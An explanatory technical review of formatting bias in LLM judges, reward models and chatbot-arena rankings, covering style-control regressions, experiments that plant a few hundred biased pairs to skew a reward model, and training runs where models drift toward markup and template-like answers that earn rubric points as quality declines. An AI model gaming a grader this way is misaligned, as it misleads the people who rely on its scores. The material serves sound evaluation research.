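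*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether formatting can lead a judge to pick the worse answer. The researchers started with 500 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept the 304 on which it still agreed with the original human choice. They measured the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the rewrite.

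| Judge | Kind | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | General model | 12.2% |
| o4-mini | General model | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General model | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General model | 22.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | General model | 22.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General model | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General model | 42.2% |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned for judging | 35.9% |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | Fine-tuned for judging | 47.9% |
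| Prometheus-7B | Fine-tuned for judging | 53.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned for judging | 61.9% |

Formatting was the most damaging of the benchmark's twelve biases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reversed 22.1% of its correct verdicts when the worse answer was rewritten with better formatting. That figure includes any verdicts that would have changed if Claude had judged the same answers again, but such noise can't account for much of it. When the rewrite added specific details to the worse answer instead, Claude reversed only 1.7% of its correct verdicts, including any changes due to noise.

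Other features of the design make the exact percentages uncertain. The filter removed pairs on which formatting had fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro, along with pairs whose content had changed, so the remaining set may be easier than the original and understate the effect of formatting. Some of the "formatting" also added words, which could overstate that effect. The paper's example adds a bold heading, "Analysis Summary", but also the phrase "After careful calculation", which could sway a judge without any markup.

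Newer judges did much better on a test with a clearer right answer. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Llama 3.3 70B added typeset equations, step headings and labels to the incorrect solutions and reduced the correct ones to plain text. Over 500 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct solution 97.6% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B 91.2%.

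Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges did on the unedited solutions, so some of the remaining errors may be ordinary math mistakes. Polished formatting therefore can't have caused Claude Opus 4.6 to get much more than 2.4% of its verdicts wrong. Fake citations reduced the accuracy of the same judge far more, which chose the correct answer only 78.8% of the time when the wrong one cited invented research.

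RM-Bench, which pairs a better and a worse answer to the same prompt, provides more evidence on 2026 judges. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), each answer exists in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed in markdown. The better answer has the more elaborate style in "easy" pairings, the styles match in "normal" ones, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in "hard" ones.

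*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that Jev, a typed decision model, was right on 89.4% of easy pairings, 85.4% of normal ones and 76.6% of hard ones. One other judge stayed between 90% and 92% throughout, while another fell from 91.9% to 70.6%. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) tested a later version of Jev, which lost 12.9 points when the worse answer was the more elaborate one. GPT-5.6 without reasoning lost 11.3 points, and thirteen other typed decision models lost between 15.0 and 33.1.

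These losses come from length and markdown together. Of the three hard pairings, only one compares a detailed plain answer with a worse answer that is equally detailed but has markdown. The other two compare a concise answer with a longer one. RM-Bench shows that elaborate presentation still makes some current judges much less accurate, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the loss is due to markdown. No published study appears to have repeated Soumik's cleaner comparison, with the same content in both versions, on LLM judges released in 2026.

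### Why close pairs are the most exposed

Zhou and colleagues found far more reversals than the error rates reported by Yin and colleagues would suggest. Zhou and colleagues used older judges, but the two studies also used different kinds of answer pairs. A correct solution has a large advantage over an incorrect one, while two answers from a preference dataset may differ only in how thorough or helpful they are.

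A small extension of the Bradley-Terry formula shows why this matters. Suppose a judge gives markdown a fixed bonus $b$, and the better answer leads by $d$ on content. If only the worse answer has markdown, the better one wins with probability

$$P = \sigma(d - b)$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 88% on pairs with equal content corresponds to a bonus of $\ln(88/12)$, or about 2. This bonus changes the better answer's chances as follows.

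| Better answer wins when formats match | Better answer wins when only the worse one has markdown |
|---|---|
| 75% | 29% |
| 90% | 55% |
| 99% | 93% |
| 99.9% | 99.3% |

The same bonus, given to the competing answer, makes a modestly favoured answer more likely to lose than win but barely changes the odds for one that is clearly better. The calculation is rough because it assumes an equal bonus on every question, and Soumik's results show that the bonus varies by topic. But it explains how a judge can strongly prefer markdown when two answers are equivalent and still choose the correct solution almost every time in a test like that of Yin and colleagues.

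Lukassen and colleagues tested other irrelevant cues, and the probabilities from their typed decision models show the expected pattern. In most tests, the cue mainly flipped verdicts the model had been unsure about. But a large lead does not always prevent a flip. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. No comparable effect has been found for markdown in the newest LLM judges, but the mathematics test is a narrow basis for ruling one out.

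A flip rate therefore depends on the test set as well as the judge. Formatting could barely affect a judge on right-or-wrong questions, yet affect the same judge quite a lot on everyday requests where two leading models both give sound advice. Leaderboards and training runs often involve such close comparisons, since similar models, or repeated samples from one model, tend to produce answers of similar quality.

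### Why judges might favour markdown

One explanation is that judges have learned an association between markdown and good answers. Preferred answers in their training data may often have had lists and headings because careful writers or stronger models used them. The judge could then treat the layout as a sign of quality even when it comes with nothing else. Soumik's results by topic fit this account. Good solutions to mathematics problems often come in steps, while good stories rarely have bullets, and the preference for markdown was much stronger on mathematics for four of the five judges. (Llama's was only slightly stronger there and peaked on factual questions.)

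Zhou and colleagues also found that, across their benchmark, models fine-tuned for judging were more sensitive to bias than general models. They suggest that the fine-tuning encourages reliance on superficial correlations. On formatting, though, model size is an obvious alternative explanation. The fine-tuned judges have only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, did worse than the fine-tuned JudgeLM-7B. Qwen3-8B, also a general model, did much better than either, so the training recipe does seem to matter, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the recipe is responsible.

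Zhou and colleagues also reduced their judges' overall sensitivity by training them on pairs in which the wrong answers had the attractive features. This result would be expected if the preference is a learned association, since the new examples contradict it. But the evidence is indirect, because training can weaken a preference whatever its origin.

Alternatively, markdown may make an answer easier for a model to process. If so, models should also retrieve information more reliably from structured text. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested this with information placed in very long prompts. Its preregistered predictions, that structured formats in general or tables in particular would beat ordinary prose, both failed. Prose did best for Claude Sonnet 5 at one prompt length and tied with tables for Claude Haiku at another, while the ranking of formats for Gemini Flash changed between neighbouring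 lengths. Judges usually read much shorter texts, so markdown could still help in grading, but these results give no reason to assume it does.

Easier processing also doesn't explain the reversals well. Clearer structure should help a judge notice the flaws in a bad answer as well as the strengths of a good one. Yet judges became more likely to choose the worse answer when Zhou and colleagues formatted it and removed the formatting from the better one. Some doubt remains, because the better answer may have become harder to follow without its formatting. Changing only the worse answer would separate the two effects.

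Finally, a judge may favour text that looks like its own writing. A Gemini model wrote the pairs in Soumik's test, and the two Gemini judges had the highest scores. Because that model wrote both versions of each answer, authorship alone gives no reason to prefer the markdown one. When Soumik had the judges compare answers by Gemini 2.5 Pro with answers by Claude Sonnet 4, they didn't uniformly favour their own model family. A resemblance in layout could still matter if the judge itself would have used markdown for that question.

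This explanation is hard to distinguish from a learned association, because both may come from the same training. A model that has learned to answer mathematics questions in numbered steps has probably also learned that such answers earn approval, so both accounts predict a strong preference for markdown on mathematics and a weak one on stories. Researchers could separate them by training a copy of a judge to write in plain prose, without new examples of good and bad answers, and then running Soumik's pairs again. If resemblance drives the preference, the copy should favour markdown less than the original. No published study appears to have tried this.

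## What people prefer, and rankings that control for style

Judges that favour headings and bullets may have learned to do so from people, in which case they are copying a real preference, at least in direction. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of answer pairs that people compared, the preferred answers were longer and had more markdown. On general questions they averaged 0.123 headings, against 0.042 for the rejected answers. That is almost three times as many, but only about one extra heading in every twelve answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports format biases in human preference data as well as in GPT-4.

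How often voters choose between differently formatted answers depends on the questions. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several sets of human votes and found that one answer used more bold or italic text than the other in 60% of pairs from a general chatbot arena, but in only 2% of pairs from PRISM, a dataset about value-laden topics.

None of this shows that headings themselves win votes, because answers with headings may be better in other ways. They may also come from stronger models, since models have recognisable formatting habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) replaced all the text in answers from commercial chat models with "xxx", keeping only the markdown, and a classifier could identify which model had written an answer 73% of the time. A vote for the more formatted answer is therefore often a vote for a particular model, and style control tries to separate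 the effect of formatting from the effect of the model.

### The regression

In a chatbot arena, a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The arena turns many such votes, or battles, into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. Style control adds the difference in formatting between the two answers:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, z_f\Big)$$

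Here $\beta_A$ is the strength of the model that wrote answer A, estimated from all its battles. (The $r_A$ in the reward-model formula belonged to a single answer.) Each $z_f$ measures how much more of feature $f$, such as bold text, answer A has than answer B. Chatbot Arena, where this method began, computes it from

$$\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

and rescales the result so that one unit is one standard deviation across all battles. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. An answer of 40 tokens differs from one of 20 by 0.33, while an answer of 520 tokens differs from one of 500 by only 0.02.

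The difference $\beta_A - \beta_B$ is the log-odds that A's model wins when the two answers match on every measured feature. The coefficient $\gamma_f$ is the change in the log-odds when answer A has one standard deviation more of feature $f$ and the other features stay the same. This change multiplies the odds by $e^{\gamma_f}$.

Suppose a regression on all the votes gives bold text a coefficient of 0.2 per standard deviation, and model X beats model Y 60% of the time while always using one standard deviation more bold text. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.41. The regression attributes 0.20 of that to bold text, which leaves 0.21, or a 55% chance of winning with equal formatting. On the usual rating scale, where 400 points mean tenfold odds, X's lead shrinks from 70 points to 36.

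The regression can estimate $\gamma_f$ only because models vary their formatting from answer to answer. If each model used the same amount of bold in all its answers, the regression could not separate the effect of simple differences in bold from differences in model strength. Most of the useful information comes from battles in which a model used more or less bold than it usually does.

### From Chatbot Arena to today's leaderboards

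LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method in August 2024, after users wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* controls for length in tokens and the number of headers, bold elements and lists. With all four features in the regression, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

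The table gives the coefficients, along with newer ones from a much smaller arena. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chat model from the same base, and people compared the resulting models in two rounds. The fits use 795 votes from round 1 and 1,096 from round 2.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, markdown only | Chatbot Arena, markdown and length | Agent-trained models, round 1 | Agent-trained models, round 2 |
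|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the Chatbot Arena votes, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 28% higher odds of winning, while the same increase in lists was associated with only 3% higher odds. Without length in the regression, the figure for lists was 12%. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so a regression that omits length attributes some of its effect to lists.

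The coefficient for bold text in the smaller arena fell from 0.223 to zero between the two rounds. The 95% intervals overlap, so the change may be due to chance, but a thousand votes are clearly too few to determine which element of markdown voters like.

Even small style coefficients can change a model's rank by many places, because its style is similar from battle to battle and many models have close ratings. Controlling for markdown alone raised Claude 3 Opus to 8th place, while controlling for length alone raised it only to 14th.

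Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, made style control its default view in May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers votes from April to July 2025, the coefficients stayed fairly stable. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without the control. The search leaderboard's default went back to the formula without style control in August 2025 because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since May 2026 the regression has also included a term for a bias toward the answer on the left, which appeared in one new kind of battle.

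Arena has a practical reason to control for style, because developers can tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The same month, Arena tried adding emoji and emotional tone to its controls, and the experimental Maverick was among the models that dropped in the rankings.

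### Evidence from French votes

The largest recent analysis, *What Wins a Vote?*, covers 137,113 French-language battles between 116 models, excluding ties. The votes come from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government launched in 2024. The analysis standardises the absolute difference in counts rather than the proportional difference, so its coefficients are not on Arena's scale. Each figure below is the change in the odds of winning when a feature increases by one standard deviation, controlling for which models wrote the answers.

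| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language features too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |

(The last column uses the 127,092 battles with every measurement.)

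For two equally strong models, the odds start at 1:1. A 19% increase makes the odds 1.19:1, which is a win probability of 1.19/2.19, or about 54%. The figure for lists falls from 16.8% to 6.6% once the regression includes the other formatting features, because answers with lists usually have bold text and headers too. Neither number is the effect of adding a list, and the study's authors warn that the data can't cleanly separate features that usually appear together.

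Controlling for the five formatting features significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models, yet the ratings before and after correlate at 0.985. The correlation is high because the changes are much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models. With so many votes, even a small change is statistically significant. Small changes also reorder models with similar ratings. Mistral Large 2512 fell from 3rd to 24th, and GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th.

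By these figures, an answer that leads by one standard deviation in each of bold, headers and lists has 38% higher odds of winning, or a 58% chance against an otherwise equal answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 88% of the time in Soumik's test, and the formula gives that probability only when the answers differ by about six standard deviations in all three features. The comparison is rough because Arena answers also differ in content, which dilutes the influence of format on the votes, so people's preference on identical content could be stronger. But Soumik's two annotators, who compared two versions of each answer, showed only a slight preference for markdown. People probably do lean toward formatted answers, and LLM judges exaggerate that preference.

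The human preference for bold also varies with the length of the conversation. In battles that ended after one question, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with only 7.4% in longer conversations. Bold may matter most to voters who have little other information to judge by. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of battles may differ in other ways.

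### When better answers are also better structured

The regression finds associations, and an association can arise even if voters ignore formatting completely. Let $q$ be the difference in content quality between two answers, beyond the usual difference between their models, and let $\delta$ be its weight in the vote. If $q$ tends to rise by $\rho$ for each standard deviation of extra bold, a regression that omits $q$ estimates roughly

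$$\hat\gamma \approx \gamma + \delta\rho$$

The 19% for bold corresponds to $\hat\gamma = 0.174$. Voters who didn't care about bold ($\gamma = 0$) would produce the same estimate if $\delta\rho$ were 0.174. This can easily happen with refusals, which are usually a sentence or two without markup and lose the vote because they don't help. The regression then attributes part of the loss to the missing bold.

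Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) uses the same kind of regression for its leaderboard, with loading time as an extra feature. Users favoured answers that took longer to load, which is hard to interpret as an effect of the wait itself, since few people enjoy waiting. Scale AI suggests that users associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, or that the regression omits another factor that explains the link. An apparent preference for formatting could likewise reflect a preference for thoroughness.

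If it does, the control penalizes models too much when their answers are both well structured and good. In the French data, models that format more tend to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. The change in a model's rating under style control correlates with its average formatting at −0.98, so the control works almost like a penalty for formatting. It penalizes a model that adds bold for show as much as one that uses bold to mark important steps.

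Controlling for style seems fair in some cases. The APIs for o3 and o4-mini did not consistently return markdown, and Scale AI showed users the responses as they arrived. Controlling for markdown alone moved o3 from 9th place to 5th. The missing markdown came from how the API delivered text and probably had little to do with the reasoning in the answers.

Benchmark comparisons don't settle whether style control removes only bias. If it did, it should bring the ranking closer to measured capability. *What Wins a Vote?* compares the rankings with seven capability benchmarks. Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven, for example from 0.717 to 0.703 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though every confidence interval includes zero. Huang and colleagues found that their ten models' benchmark progress correlated with human ratings at 0.73 without style control and 0.72 with it.

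These results are weak evidence against the idea that style control reveals a model's true ability. The French study could match only 10 to 38 models per benchmark, and GPT-5.3, the most striking case, was not among those matched to the Epoch index. Turning on style control moved it from 47th place to 1st on Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026. Benchmarks with fixed answers also don't score clear explanation, so they can't show whether voters were right to value structure.

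Length raises the same difficulty. After round 1, the agents in Huang and colleagues' study received the votes on their own models and trained them further. One model's median answer length rose from 61 tokens to 508 after retraining, and its gap to the reference model shrank from 207 points to 35, even with length and formatting controlled. The adjustment may be too weak for such extreme differences, but the longer answers probably also contained useful information that the short ones had left out.

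### Why it does not correct a single answer

A leaderboard gives each model one score, averaged over hundreds or thousands of votes. The formatting coefficients therefore only have to be right on average, because an adjustment that is too large in one battle and too small in the next partly cancels out. A grader scores individual answers, so an error in the adjustment for one answer stays in that answer's score.

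In the French results, the average effect of a formatting feature hides large differences between tasks. One standard deviation more bold went with 38.9% higher odds of winning when people asked for advice but 11.8% lower odds for translations, although the translation figure could be chance. Code blocks went with higher odds on coding questions (+13.1%) and lower odds on writing tasks (−6.1%). Subtracting the average bonus would penalise code blocks in the answers that need them. The fullest French regression, which included every model's rating and all the measured features, picked the actual winner only 64.2% of the time in the data used to fit it. That is accurate enough to rank 116 models but not to predict individual votes reliably.

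The formula can't be applied directly to pointwise scoring, because its features are differences between two answers and a pointwise grader is given only one. The grader would need a reference level of formatting, and the right level differs between, for example, installation steps and a condolence letter.

The coefficients also reflect the preferences of the people who voted. A judge that favors markdown far more than those voters do needs a larger correction, estimated from its own verdicts. Researchers have built corrections into reward models using separate methods that change how the model scores each answer.

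### Nuisance or part of quality

Some developers treat formatting as a nuisance. Scale AI, for example, controls for style to measure "core model capabilities". On this view, two versions of the bread answer deserve the same score because they contain the same information. A grader should then predict how people would vote if both answers had the same formatting, which $\beta_A - \beta_B$ describes. Raw human votes also reflect formatting, so anyone who uses them to train or check a grader has to correct for it first.

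The opposing view holds that formatting is part of an answer's quality, because answers are meant to be read. Research on teaching materials gives this view some support. *What Wins a Vote?* cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar signals improved what learners remembered and could apply. On this view, a grader should predict which version readers would choose, and it has a format bias only where its choices differ from theirs. Testing for that bias requires readers to compare versions for each kind of task, and they have to see the answers as users will, whether the markup is rendered or appears as raw asterisks.

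A judge that matched Soumik's two annotators would meet this second target and narrowly miss the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose markdown almost every time, misses both.

The two targets can also produce different winners. In the second round of Huang and colleagues' study, the best agent-trained model and NVIDIA's own version were about level with style control, at 1,061 and 1,054 points. In extra battles between them, people chose NVIDIA's model 39 times and the agent-trained model 18 times, with 8 undecided. Some of these battles used web search, which the ratings exclude. The votes would be useful to someone deciding which model to offer the public, though someone comparing the substance of the models' answers might prefer the controlled ratings.

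The two views differ partly over whether structure helps readers or only attracts them, which is an empirical question. No number of votes can settle it, but an experiment could test it by randomly assigning people to formatted or plain versions of the same answer and then checking what they had understood. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and markdown, and *What Wins a Vote?* was still calling for such experiments two years later.

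Until then, *What Wins a Vote?* recommends that arenas publish both rankings side by side. A grader that supplies a reward has to return one number, so its developer must choose one target or combine the two openly. A rubric can combine them by making structure a separate criterion with a visible weight.

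## Format bias in reward models and its effect on training

Developers train reward models on the same kind of comparisons that leaderboards correct with style control, but standard training does not correct for style. A reward model can therefore learn to give responses higher scores for using markup.

A simplified score shows how large that addition becomes. Let $r = q + b\,m$, where $q$ depends on the content, $m$ is 1 for a formatted answer and 0 for a plain one, and $b$ is the bonus for formatting. The bonus cancels when both answers in a pair have the same format, so only pairs with one formatted and one plain answer affect $b$. Suppose the content in those pairs is equally good, and annotators chose the formatted answer in a share $p$ of them. The average loss is

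$$-p\log\sigma(b) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-b)$$

and it is lowest at $b = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. If annotators chose the formatted answer 60% of the time, the bonus is 0.41.

The reward model then adds 0.41 to the score of every formatted answer. Given formatted and unformatted versions of the same answer, the annotators would prefer the formatted one 60% of the time, but the reward model would rank it first every time. It would also rank a formatted answer above any unformatted answer that would otherwise score the same.

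As in the arena regressions, the bonus also includes the effect of any content advantage that tends to accompany formatting and that the reward model can't detect.

### Seven graders on the same content

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured this bias. They collected answers from seven small chat models, picked those that contained a given pattern, such as bold type, and removed only that pattern. This gave them 200 pairs for each of six patterns. They recorded how often each of seven graders preferred the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win, so an unbiased grader would score about 50%.

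| Grader | Kind | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Links | Exclamation marks | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | LLM judge | 89.5% | 75.75% | 86.75% | 87.25% | 80.5% | 88.75% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | Judge fine-tuned for comparisons | 99.25% | 88.75% | 97.25% | 75% | 77.75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model 8B | Compares two answers | 97% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.75% | 64.25% | 47.75% |
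| ArmoRM 8B | Reward model with several quality scores | 98% | 50.5% | 55% | 27% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX 8B | Reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15% | 64.5% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias 8B | Reward model | 77.5% | 84% | 28% | 62% | 38% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | Chat model that also yields a reward | 37.5% | 50% | 26.5% | 58% | 72% | 21% |

(An affirmative opening is a phrase such as "Sure, here are". The paper's fuller breakdown into wins, ties and losses gives 82% for Zephyr on lists and implies 71% for GPT-4 Turbo, so the list column is less certain than the others.)

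Six of the seven graders favoured bold, and Zephyr leaned against it. Only GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic favoured all six patterns by a wide margin. GPT-4 Turbo picked the bold version 80% of the time, declared a tie 19% of the time and picked the plain version 1% of the time. In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, bold type or lists also reversed GPT-4 Turbo's ranking of two different answers.

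A reward model almost never gives two texts exactly the same score, so even a tiny bonus for bold text can produce a win rate near 100%. The percentages therefore don't measure the size of that bonus. GPT-4 Turbo could choose a tie and did so on more than half of the list pairs.

FsfairX's training data supports the idea that the preferences are learned. In the 700,000 pairs, links appeared in 2.15% of preferred answers and 1.89% of rejected ones. Affirmative openings were also slightly more common in preferred answers, and exclamation marks slightly less common. FsfairX's win rates show the same three preferences much more strongly, as one would expect if a small score bonus decides between otherwise equal answers. Zephyr fits this explanation less well because it favours exclamation marks, which were slightly rarer in the preferred answers of its training set, UltraFeedback.

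Training a reward model to counter other biases doesn't necessarily remove format bias. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further on data meant to counter several known biases, but not format bias. Its preference for bold fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Removing and adding formatted examples

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, whose preference labels come from GPT-4. They removed every formatted example, then added small numbers of pairs in which the answers differed only in bold or lists and the formatted answer was always the chosen one. The table combines these runs with two later runs from the same paper, one on unfiltered data and one with the formatted examples removed again.

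| Training data | Bold wins | Lists win |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unfiltered | 89.0% | 92.5% |
| Formatted examples removed, first run | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| Formatted examples removed, later run | 49.0% | 52.5% |
| First run plus 0.14% biased pairs | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| First run plus 0.35% biased pairs | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| First run plus 0.70% biased pairs | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| First run plus 1.40% biased pairs | – | 79.5% |

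(Each figure in the rows with biased pairs comes from a separate reward model, trained with extra pairs for that pattern only.)

A few hundred biased pairs were enough to raise the win rate to 88% for bold and 77.5% for lists. The simplified score explains why so few suffice. The two answers in each biased pair differ only in markup, so the reward model can fit the label only by raising the bonus $b$. Because the formatted answer always wins, $p$ is 1 and the best-fitting bonus is infinite. The other pairs contain no markup, so fitting them does not lower the bonus.

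The unfiltered data produced a preference at least as strong, even though it contained no planted pairs. This may be the most important result in the table, because it shows that an ordinary preference dataset can produce this bias.

Zhang and colleagues read the 57.5% as evidence that removing formatted examples leaves a significant bias toward bold. But with 200 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 64%, and the later run gave 49%. Filtering seems to have removed most or all of the direct preference. Its main drawback is that it deleted 57% of the training pairs, because so many answers contain lists. On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, accuracy fell in all four categories, by 3.7 to 7.6 points.

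### A boxed answer and a heading

A reward model can also learn to prefer one format over another. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench in 28 ways that should not change the ranking of the answers. In RewardBench's mathematics problems, the correct solution always gives its final result in a LaTeX box and the incorrect one always gives it under the markdown heading "# Answer", so a grader could get every problem right by looking for the box. One of the alterations swaps the two formats and leaves the mathematics unchanged.

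| Grader | Original format | Formats swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 8B | 95% | 73% |
| Skywork-Reward Gemma 27B | 91% | 71% |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 95% | 80% |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 97% | 83% |
| GRM 3B | 93% | 80% |
| URM 8B | 98% | 91% |
| GRM 8B | 91% | 86% |
| Self-taught evaluator 70B | 84% | 79% |
| QRM 8B | 55% | 53% |
| InternLM2 20B | 94% | 95% |

The average loss is about ten points. For the smaller Skywork reward model, the format decided the ranking on at least a fifth of the problems. A grader that used only the format would have dropped from 100% to zero, so most verdicts still depended on something else. InternLM2 was unaffected, which shows a reward model can score well on these problems without using the format.

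Here the markdown heading was the losing format. In mathematics data, boxed answers may well be associated with careful solutions, so the result fits a learned association better than a general preference for markdown. A tester who only adds bullets and bold text can therefore miss a format bias.

Larger and newer reward models also show format bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter model that led RewardBench in December 2025. On RM-Bench, it was right on 92.8% of the easy pairings, where the better answer is the more elaborate one, and on 52.4% of the hard ones. When it picked the best and worst of five answers to the same prompt, the best had more bold in 66.8% of the pairs that differed in bold. The figures for two much smaller reward models were 65.3% and 67.1%, so size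 made no visible difference. The answers also differed in content, so these percentages don't measure format bias alone.

### From the score to the trained model

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. A model writes $n$ answers, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. Zhang and colleagues used this method with Llama 3 8B Instruct and a reward model that they had biased toward both bold and lists. As $n$ grew, the share of returned answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The growth is modest because selection can only choose among the answers the model has written. If all the answers to a question have lists, or none do, a preference for lists can't affect whether the returned answer has one.

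Training removes that limit by changing what the model writes. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Here, each pair contained the answers that the reward model scored highest and lowest out of five for the same prompt. Iterative DPO repeats the process with new answers from the updated model. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model writes answers throughout training, the reward model scores each one, and small updates make high-scoring answers more likely.

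The table shows results for a version of Llama 3 8B that initially used very little bold. The last two rows show models that other groups trained from the same starting point, with their own reward models and without the planted pairs.

| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval win rate | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
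| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |
| Another group's iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% |
| Another group's PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% |

Three rounds of DPO raised the share of answers containing bold from 0.37% to more than a quarter, while one round on the same total number of prompts raised it far less. Repeated rounds have a larger effect because each one gives the next more bold answers to learn from. With five answers per prompt, at most about 2% of prompts in the first round had a bold answer for the reward model to choose. That round raised the share of bold answers to roughly 4%, so up to a fifth of prompts could have one in the second round.

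The win rates may overstate how much the answers improved. AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model, and it corrects for length but not for markup. The win rate tripled while mathematics scores changed by only a few points. Some of the gain in win rate may be real, but a judge from the same model family chose bolded text over identical plain text in four out of five cases.

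More formatting after training doesn't by itself prove that the reward model had a format bias. In a separate DPO experiment, using the reward model trained without formatted examples also increased bold and lists, even though this reward model showed little direct preference for them. Perhaps it rewarded detailed, well-organised answers, which Llama tends to write with bullets. The planted bias added to this effect, since using the reward model trained with extra bold pairs increased bold more.

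Shinoda and colleagues found a similar increase with reward models that nobody had biased on purpose. They trained Gemma 2 9B with DPO and counted the double asterisks that mark bold. The average answer had 14.8 before training, 21.2 after training with a reward model called GRM, and 18.6 with FsfairX. Longer answers account for nearly all of the increase with FsfairX, because the number of markers relative to length rose by only 3%. With GRM it rose by 23%, so the Gemma model trained with GRM also used bold more densely.

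### Rubric rewards

A rubric can also reward formatting, through a criterion such as "well-organized". In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that many rubrics repeat such generic criteria across prompts. They give the hypothetical example of a model that opens every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and earns the point regardless of content.

The point can matter more than its weight suggests. Rubric-based training often uses GRPO, a method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation:

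$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma_R}$$

Suppose 16 answers satisfy the same content criteria, and four of them also earn a small extra reward $d$ for organisation. The average rises by $d/4$ and the standard deviation is $0.43d$, so the four answers get an advantage of $0.75d / 0.43d$, or about 1.7, whatever the size of $d$. When a single criterion is all that separates the answers, it affects the model as strongly if it is worth 1% of the reward as if it is worth 50%.

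In rubric-based training runs from 2026, models did drift toward what earns points. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the grader, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate benchmark every 20 steps. The score from GPT-4o mini kept rising and reached 72%. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the answers became more uniform and template-like. Dropping a random half of the criteria at each step slowed the decline, probably because no single shortcut could then raise the score every time.

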